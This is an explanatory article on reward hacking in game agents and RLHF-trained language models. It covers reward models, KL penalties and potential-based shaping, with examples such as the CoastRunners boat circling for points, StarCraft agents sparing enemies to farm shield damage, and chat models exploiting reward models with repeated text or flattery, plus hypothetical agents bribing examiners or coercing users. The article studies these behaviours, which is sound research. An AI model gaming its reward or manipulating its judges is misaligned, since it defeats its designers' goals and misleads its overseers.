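# Reward exploitation in game-playing agents and in language models trained on learned reward models

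## Background: how game agents and language models get their rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that grades the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make highly graded actions more likely. Researchers trained the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s this way. Since about 2019, they have also used it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of the next word, into assistants that answer questions.

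A game's software computes the reward for a game-playing agent, while in the standard method for training chat models, a second neural network trained on people's judgements computes it. Both kinds of system sometimes increase their reward without doing what their designers wanted, and they tend to do it in different ways.

### One game and one chat response

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained purely on games against itself. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. In chess, AlphaZero's policy is a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move. A search over possible continuations then refines these probabilities. One whole game is an episode. AlphaZero receives no reward during the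 game. When the game ends, the software applies the rules of chess to the final position and returns −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. A reward computed from how the episode ended is an outcome reward.

The quantity that the training algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many systems count later rewards for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

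$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward at the end, every move in a won game has a return of +1, the blunders included. Sorting out which moves deserved the credit takes a great many games.

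Suppose a user asks a chat model, "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The policy is the language model itself. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the response is generated one token at a time. When the response is complete, the second network takes the question and response as input and outputs a single score, and the episode ends.

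A language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a much simpler environment than a chess program. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) lists the changes from ordinary reinforcement learning: the question comes from a fixed dataset, the answer doesn't affect which question comes next, and the score covers the whole response, usually with no discounting. Specialists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each response is treated as one action that earns one reward. By contrast, a single match of the video game Dota 2 takes about 20,000 decisions.

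Lambert's list also includes the model's starting point. AlphaZero started from random play, so it had no existing skill for training to damage. A chat model can already write fluent, mostly sensible text when reinforcement learning begins, and the optimization can ruin that ability.

### What earned a reward in five game systems

Five systems come up often in arguments about game rewards. DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero followed a year later. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, in April 2019. AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II later that year.

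| System | Reward signal in training | What computes it |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Change in the game score, cut down to +1, 0 or −1 | The Atari emulator, then one line of training code |
| AlphaGo | Win or loss | The rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | Win, draw or loss | The rules of chess, shogi or Go |
| OpenAI Five | Winning, plus shaped rewards for gold, experience and the like | The Dota 2 engine, with weights that the developers chose |
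| AlphaStar | Result of the match | The StarCraft II engine |

No human judge sits in the last column. The same game always earns the same number, however strange the play was.

Still, the rows differ more than they appear to. Atari scores run on very different scales from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with every gain turned into +1 and every loss into −1, which let them use one learning rate throughout. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that the agent therefore cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state their goal as winning, but they train OpenAI Five on the sum of many rewards, only one of which is for winning. The others are shaped rewards, which are given for intermediate steps to make a long task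 learnable.

Some of these systems also used human play as training data. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, and only its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. Google DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar's training began with agents that had already been trained to imitate examples (supervised learning). In this respect, AlphaStar is more like a chat model than like AlphaZero.

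A true reward is a signal that matches what the designer wants on every outcome the agent can reach. A proxy reward is a signal that training optimizes in place of what the designer wants, and the two can differ. If the designer of a chess program wants wins under the rules of chess, +1 for a win looks like a true reward. It is debatable whether the rewards in the other rows of the table are true rewards.

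### From human comparisons to a reward

Most useful tasks have no final position to score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note that Atari games come with a score, and Dota 2 and StarCraft II end with a clear winner, but answering emails or running a business comes with no reward function. Success in these tasks is defined only by the intentions of the person who wants them done.

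Reinforcement learning needs far too many attempts for people to grade each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare a small sample of behaviour, less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They fitted a network to the answers and used the network to grade everything else. They developed this method, which is now used to train chat models, on agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots.

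This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and that other developers copied.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a general text predictor, to imitate those examples. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model can already follow instructions, and the next step starts from it.

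In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt instead of writing their own. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded many paired comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

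How does a network that puts out one number per response learn from pairs? The link is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and equal scores make it 50%. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. If the labeler picked B, the adjustment pushes the two scores towards each other.

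The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%. A reward-model score of 1 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another response's score, unlike a reward of +1 in chess, which means a win. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the probability that one would beat the other. RLHF is odd in that it uses the estimated rating as the training target. By contrast, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on the result of each game and used Elo ratings to measure how strong it had become.

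Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. On ordinary responses, then, a reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. But most of the comparisons used responses that the model from the first step had written, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate reward models are on the unusual responses that heavy optimization may produce.

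That optimization is the third step. The researchers took about 31,000 new prompts with no human labels. In a loop that involved no people, the model responded to the prompts, the reward model scored each response, and PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm also used for OpenAI Five, adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

RLHF is no longer the only method used in such training. Lambert describes current recipes with many rounds of training, some of which use verifiable rewards. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. RLHF is still the usual method when no such check exists.

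### Measuring distance from the starting point

In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token on which the policy drifted from the supervised model, with the stated aim of reducing overoptimization of the reward model. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Experiments track real quality with a gold reward, a measure that stands in for the truth.

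The penalty is built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

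The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two answers are possible, "yes" and "no", and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0, and one that always answers "yes" has a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result (to 0.51 nats in the 0.9 example).

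The divergence is large when the policy favors responses that were rare under the reference policy. If the policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. If the reference policy would never have given that response, the divergence is infinite.

Put together, the quantity that RLHF maximizes for a response $y$ is, on average,

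$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the developers choose $\beta$. The second term is the KL penalty. Take a response with a score of 2 that has become ten times more likely than it was. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response counts as 1.77. Raising $\beta$ ties the policy more tightly to its starting point, and lowering it leaves more room to chase the score. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum, and this is why the penalty can fall on each token separately.

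### Where a loophole can lie

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend. Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily reward hacking. Leike and colleagues recall AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win, and the move helped it do so. An agent that collects its reward through a bug in the simulator may look just as inventive, but it hasn't done what its designers wanted. The reward alone can't distinguish the two cases, so one also has to know what the designers intended.

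The loophole can lie in the rule that converts a game's score into a reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes agents that trained on clipped rewards, as DQN did, and learned to avoid strikes and spares in *Bowling*, probably because clipping removes the bonus for knocking down all the pins. The fault was in the developers' rule rather than in the game or its scoreboard, and anyone who reads that line of code can find it and change it.

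The flaw can also lie in the environment. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier project that evolved a separate strategy for each Atari game by running it repeatedly against the same deterministic sequence of events. Some of the strategies exploited design flaws in the games. In a simulator exploit like this, the score may be exactly what the designer wants the agent to increase, but the agent increases it through a flaw in the environment. Fixing the exploit requires changing the game or the emulator, and the scoring rule can stay as it is.

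The flaw can also lie in a learned reward model, where it is harder to locate. The InstructGPT reward model has 6 billion parameters, and no single one contains the mistake. Some of the error may come from the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers were not the users who had written the prompts, and could misread what those users wanted. The network then adds error by imitating the labelers imperfectly. As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons while the agent trained, and found that this prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

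A chess program can exploit only flaws in its rules or software, while a chat model trained with RLHF can also exploit flaws in its learned reward model. Does this explain why the two kinds of agent exploit their rewards so differently, or does the difference come from something else, such as the policy's starting point or the range of things it can do?

AlphaStar, like chat models, was trained with a KL penalty, in its case for straying from its supervised policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) quotes the reason AlphaStar's developers gave for the penalty, which was to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", not to guard against a faulty reward.

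## The case that a game win is a true reward and a reward model is a proxy

One answer is that the difference comes mostly from the reward. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, so training it to win more often gave them more of what they wanted. A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people like, and a program optimized hard enough for that score ends up exploiting the estimate's errors.

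Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued in an August 2024 post on X, *RLHF is just barely RL*, that a game win is a true reward and a reward model is a proxy.

### AlphaGo trained on human taste

Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chat models. Labelers compare about 100,000 pairs of Go positions, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. AlphaGo then learns to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly, and its training never uses the result of a game.

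He expects the result to be a weak player, for two reasons. One is that a position can look good to most labelers and still be lost. The network would learn that mistake, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because labelers who share a misconception will keep repeating it.

The other reason, which Karpathy considers much worse, is that training would steer play towards positions unlike any the labelers saw. The network's scores for those positions would be close to arbitrary, and a few positions would score very high by chance. Researchers call such positions adversarial examples.

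High accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't prevent reward exploitation. Suppose a reward model for chat answers gives good answers a score of 2, but gives a score of 10 to one kind of nonsense that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 tries. A test on 10,000 sampled answers would include about one case of it, and the reward model would look nearly perfect. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the policy with the highest average score writes only that nonsense.

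Karpathy describes chat models that start answering many prompts with "The the the the the", which the reward model rates as excellent. Developers can add these answers to the reward model's training data with low scores, but the chat model then finds other adversarial examples, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. He gives no measurements.

He does think RLHF is useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparisons draw on knowledge that written examples would miss. But he argues that human comparisons support only a little optimization, while a win in Go supports as much as anyone can run.

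Chess researchers have built systems close to the imagined AlphaGo. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted preferences between positions from experts' notes on chess games and used them to set the weights of an evaluation function. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a network that also compares two positions, but its labels come from game results. One position comes from a game that White won and the other from a game that Black won, and the network learns to tell which is which. These labels are noisy, since White can be losing at move 20 and win after Black blunders at move 40. That noise mostly averages out over millions of positions, but a misconception that experts share would remain in labels drawn from their notes.

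Labels of this kind would fix Karpathy's first problem but not the second, because a network trained on results can still be badly wrong about a strange position. Neither project trained a policy by reinforcement learning against its evaluation function, so neither tested for the failure that worried him most.

### Move 37 and the ceiling on human judgement

Labelers can also underrate good behavior, in which case the policy fails to learn it rather than exploiting the reward model. This is the main worry of Silver and Sutton (2025) in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where a rater grades an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, so the raters' understanding limits how well it can perform.

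AlphaGo's Move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, shows what such a ceiling would have excluded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of it. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, and Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. Silver recalls that players wondered whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. In DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot and his colleagues were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go, even though the colleague explaining it to them knew both Go and the program well.

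If Karpathy's labelers had compared that position with the one after a conventional move, most of them would presumably have picked the conventional one. The reward model would have learned to give lower scores to shoulder hits on the fifth line, and training would have made AlphaGo less likely to play them. AlphaGo was actually rewarded for winning, so people's opinions of the move didn't affect its reward.

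Something similar happened in poker. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars on a pot of 100. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which its developer, Noam Brown, said that strong players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with very bad play. Professionals now use them more often.

Surprising strategies aren't always welcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and a Lego-stacking robot at the other. The robot's designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the task was specified correctly, though they concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.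 These two cases are easy to distinguish because the robot's designers could see at once that the blocks weren't stacked, while AlphaGo's designers had no reason to object to a legal move that helped win the game.

### Rewards grounded in consequences

Silver and Sutton want to give agents outside games the same freedom from human opinion. They propose grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. An expert who grades a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging the cake, while a person who eats it and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would name a goal, and a network would choose the relevant signals and combine them into a reward, adjusting over time based on the user's satisfaction.

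Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent can game these signals too. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe the examiner. If it includes the user's feedback, the agent can force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes compares the space of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", and adjusting the mix of signals doesn't help if every available mix is exploitable.

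These are thought experiments about agents far more capable than today's. Byrnes accepts that the usual remedy of training an agent, seeing what it does, correcting the reward and retraining works for current systems. He expects it to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton rely on much the same remedy. They compare it to the way people revise a goal when they notice others gaming it, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

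Byrnes has the stronger argument on the narrower question of what protected Go from reward exploitation. Basing a reward on consequences measured in the world isn't enough, because the measurement can still differ from the goal. A step count, for example, can rise without any improvement in fitness. The Go reward avoided this problem because the result of a game is the same thing as winning or losing it.

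### Five properties of a win in Go

Karpathy describes Go as an environment with constrained dynamics and a reward that is "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game". That description depends on at least five separate properties.

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and didn't mind how, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. Whether a win is the true reward depends on the designers' goal as well as the game. Someone building a program to teach beginners might want instructive games, and for them a win would be a proxy. Developers of chat models want many things at once. In an example from the RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a model asked to explain opportunity cost should be clear, accurate and complete. The reward model has to combine these qualities into one number, and a policy can raise that number by improving on one quality while getting worse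 on another.

The rules of Go also decide the winner exactly. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, but that score can be wrong. There may not be a right answer for it to match, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of comparisons.

Go also has a closed set of legal moves. A player places a stone on one of 361 points or passes, and AlphaGo has no move that edits the result. The rules cover every arrangement of stones that play can reach, including those no one has ever seen, while a reward model learns from a limited sample of answers and must extrapolate to the rest. This difference doesn't depend on the number of possibilities, which is too large to check in either case. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are up to $3^{361}$ arrangements of the board, or about $10^{172}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there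 are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

A chat model's output affects the people who judge it, even though the model can only produce tokens and so seems to have a closed set of moves, as a game-playing agent does. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume an agent can't influence its own task specification. That assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator but fails when the specification is a person's preferences. If flattery swayed the labelers' comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding flattery after the labeling ends.

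The highest reward in a game is +1, for a win. Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, so exploiting a single error can raise the average reward much more. If a policy that doesn't exploit errors scores 2 on every prompt, its average is 2. Another policy might produce gibberish that scores 50 on one prompt in ten and score 0 on the rest. Its average is 5, so training favours it. Developers could compress the scores into a fixed range to remove these extremes, but a bad answer could still get the highest score.

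Finally, a Go program trained by self-play faces an opponent that improves as fast as it does. Every win for one side is a loss for the other, so a trick that depends on a blunder stops working once the opponent learns the reply. In the standard RLHF loop, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. If repeating "the" scores well, it keeps scoring well until a person steps in. Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, can correct such errors, but more slowly than a self-play opponent does.

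A reward model for chat answers has none of the five properties in full. If the designer wants only the win, the rules decide it exactly, and the agent can't act outside them, then the reward is true on every outcome the agent can reach. The other two properties, a limit on the reward and an opponent, aren't needed for this. No opponent is needed to confirm that a Rubik's cube is solved, and an exact score with no upper limit contains no error to exploit. The limit and the opponent matter when the reward has a flaw, because a limit reduces how much the agent gains from the flaw and an opponent shortens how long the trick works.

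It is hard to choose a reward with all five properties for open-ended tasks. Karpathy asks how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Karpathy went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, where he called the years researchers spent on reinforcement learning in games "a misstep". He had wanted agents that could do something like an accountant's job, and he couldn't see how games would lead to them.

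### What should happen if the reward is the explanation

In its strongest form, this view predicts that exploitation should vanish when the reward is exact in the full sense, for any kind of policy, in games, language or any other domain. It also predicts that exploitation should return when any one of the five properties is missing. By the reasoning above, this second prediction is too strong for the limit and the opponent, because the absence of either should only make an existing flaw worse.

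| Missing property | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The designer wants only what the reward counts | Run up the score while neglecting the rest of the task |
| The rules decide the reward exactly | Seek out cases that the scorer gets wrong, even in a game |
| The agent can act only within the rules | Collect reward through a bug or by influencing the judge |
| The reward has an upper limit | Give up ordinary good behaviour for one freak payoff |
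| An opponent punishes bad play | Repeat the same trick for as long as training lasts |

Two kinds of experiment would separate the effect of the reward from other possible causes, such as the policy's starting point. If the reward is the cause, a game agent that gets its reward from a network fitted to human judgements should start to behave like an over-trained chat model, and a language model with an exact reward should stop behaving that way.

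Karpathy has wavered on whether language models can have a reward that cannot be gamed. In December 2025, his *2025 LLM Year in Review* described verifiable rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and said that this allowed much longer training than RLHF. But The Decoder's article *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports that he called the reward functions of reinforcement learning "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. If verifiable rewards cannot be gamed, a language model trained to pass unit tests should exploit its reward no more than AlphaZero does.

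## The case that a game score is also a proxy

The argument from Go depends on a designer who wants only to win. But in many of the games that researchers use, the people who train agents on the score usually want something that it tracks only roughly, such as finishing a race or escaping a dungeon. On the opposing view, a game score is a true reward only for someone who cares about the score itself, even if the software computes it perfectly.

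### Two ways to judge a loophole

Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives on an agent that exploits a loophole. A researcher developing a learning algorithm uses an Atari game to test whether the algorithm can reach a high score. An algorithm that does so through a loophole has still passed the test, and finding the loophole may even be a sign that it is powerful. For someone who wants the task done, the same behaviour is a failure, even though it earns the same reward.

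The Atari score was close to a true reward for the researchers who built DQN, because they were testing an algorithm and did not need *Bowling* to be played well for its own sake.

Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak algorithm may never find an intricate loophole that a strong one finds easily. A score can therefore be a good proxy for years and then stop working because the training improved.

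### A boat race with no finish

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, describes the best-known example. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and Amodei and Clark assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

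The boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, without needing to finish the race.

Later accounts get two details wrong. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but it is a web game that OpenAI ran through Universe, its own software for training agents. Krakovna and colleagues say the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, which suggests that researchers had added those points to help it learn, but the points were the game's ordinary score. OpenAI used as its reward a score that the game's makers had designed for human players, who already knew that the point of a race is to finish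 it.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is to repair. Suppose the course takes 60 steps and its targets are worth 100 points in total, while a 6-step loop in a lagoon by the starting line is worth 30 points each time. In a 60-step episode, finishing scores 100 points and looping ten times scores 300. The designers could add a bonus for finishing, but it would have to exceed 200 points to make finishing the better choice, and designers who haven't noticed the lagoon have no reason to set it that high.

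If the episode can last up to 120 steps and ends when the boat crosses the line, the agent can loop for 60 steps, collect 300 points, and then complete the course for another 100 plus the bonus. Without discounting, this beats going straight to the finish by 300 points, however large the bonus is. The boat still finishes, but later than the designers wanted.

In 2016, Amodei and Clark suggested human feedback as one remedy, and thought that a very small amount of it might have stopped the circling. They also suggested inferring a reward for a new game from the rewards of many similar games, but warned that a neural network used for this might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

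### NetHack scores without progress

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", a player has to descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get out again. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to build a program that could do this. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median game score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score determined the ranking.

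The score is some evidence of skill. In a sample of 20,000 winning human games, the average was 6.98 million points, while the best program's median was 5,300. But a game can be won with as few as 12,200 points, and some expert players try to win with the lowest score possible.

Many teams raised their scores in ways that took them no closer to winning. Some programs kept their characters on the first levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters. The organizers assigned characters in rotation, including weak ones such as the Tourist, and keeping weak characters alive raises a median score more than an occasional brilliant run by a strong one. Hambro and colleagues think this caution also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. Other programs stopped playing once they reached a certain score, to avoid using up the time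 allowed for the evaluation.

The top three NetHack entries were hand-coded bots that did no learning, and the winning neural entry used a network for fighting and hand-written rules for the rest. Dharna and colleagues are therefore only partly right that agents "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the upper levels as intentional. NetHack is thus weaker evidence than CoastRunners about what reinforcement learning does, but it supports the wider claim about scores, because people who optimized the score by hand also neglected the dungeon.

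### StarCraft agents that let the enemy recover

Unlike the previous two cases, a benchmark built on StarCraft II shows the true goal getting worse during training. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up 14 small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier on one side and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also includes points for damaging and killing enemy units. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the values as 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle.

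Some enemy units have shields that absorb damage and slowly regenerate. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover, and then shoot the shields down again for more reward.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tracks this exploit over a training run. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are stronger up close. The Stalkers have to shoot, run away and shoot again. After brief training, they won almost every battle. Then the average reward climbed quickly while the win rate fell and became unstable.

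The rewards explain why. Suppose each point of damage earns one point of reward, and one Zealot is left. Killing it earns 210 points plus its remaining health, and ends the episode. If the Stalkers can strip more than that from its shield before time runs out, they earn more by sparing it, even though Samvelyan and colleagues count running out of time as a defeat. The highest-scoring plan would be to drain the shield until the last moment and then kill the Zealot, which leaves little room for error and may be why the win rate was erratic.

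This is overoptimization without a reward model or a human judge. A formula that fits on one line was enough.

### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of shaped reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their proof, begins with a bicycle that has to reach a goal a few steps to its right. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. A step right now earns 2 points and a step left still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it steps right and back, and it can repeat this forever.

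Klassen's example has a real counterpart. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

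$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Give the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and set $\gamma = 1$. A step right still brings 3 extra points, but a step left now takes 3 away. Going right and back earns 2 and then loses 4, for a total of −2, which is what the trip cost before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens around any loop. If the agent passes through states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ and returns to $s_1$, the extra rewards without discounting are

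$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_n)] = 0$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

With discounting, the extra rewards along a path of $T$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_T$ add up to $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterizing all the reward changes that have this property.

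The StarCraft reward would have met the condition if the agents had lost a point for every point of shield that an enemy regained. The extra reward would then have tracked a potential (the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields), and the agents would have gained nothing by waiting for shields to recover.

The theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't help with CoastRunners, because it only guarantees that shaping won't change which policies are optimal under an existing reward, and in CoastRunners the score was the whole reward. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless cite the game as an example of shaping that wasn't potential-based. If OpenAI had made the target points cancel around every loop, the boat would have gained nothing by circling, but it would also have gained nothing by finishing unless someone wrote a reward for that.

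Potential-based shaping also requires some knowledge of the task. Klassen notes that an ideal potential would equal each state's expected return under the best possible play, and nobody knows that value for a hard game before training. The practical gains can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal improvement in learning speed, though the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to changes in their scale.

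### The extra rewards in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five is a good test of how dangerous shaping is, because it became a champion despite its shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. The weights look alarming because winning the game is worth 5, while a barracks, one of the buildings a team must defend, is worth 6.

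As one deliberate safeguard, Berner and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Without the subtraction, two copies of the same policy playing each other could both have gained reward from a long, peaceful game. With it, if both teams avoid fighting and every hero collects gold worth 3 points, each hero's reward is 3 − 3 = 0.

They also had to deal with rivalry inside a team. Some rewards went only to the hero that took the action, which could lead a hero to chase its own gold at its teammates' expense. Berner and colleagues therefore blended each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$:

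$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

They called $\tau$ "team spirit". A hero that earns 10 on a team that averages 4 receives 10 if $\tau = 0$, 7 if $\tau = 0.5$ and 4 if $\tau = 1$.

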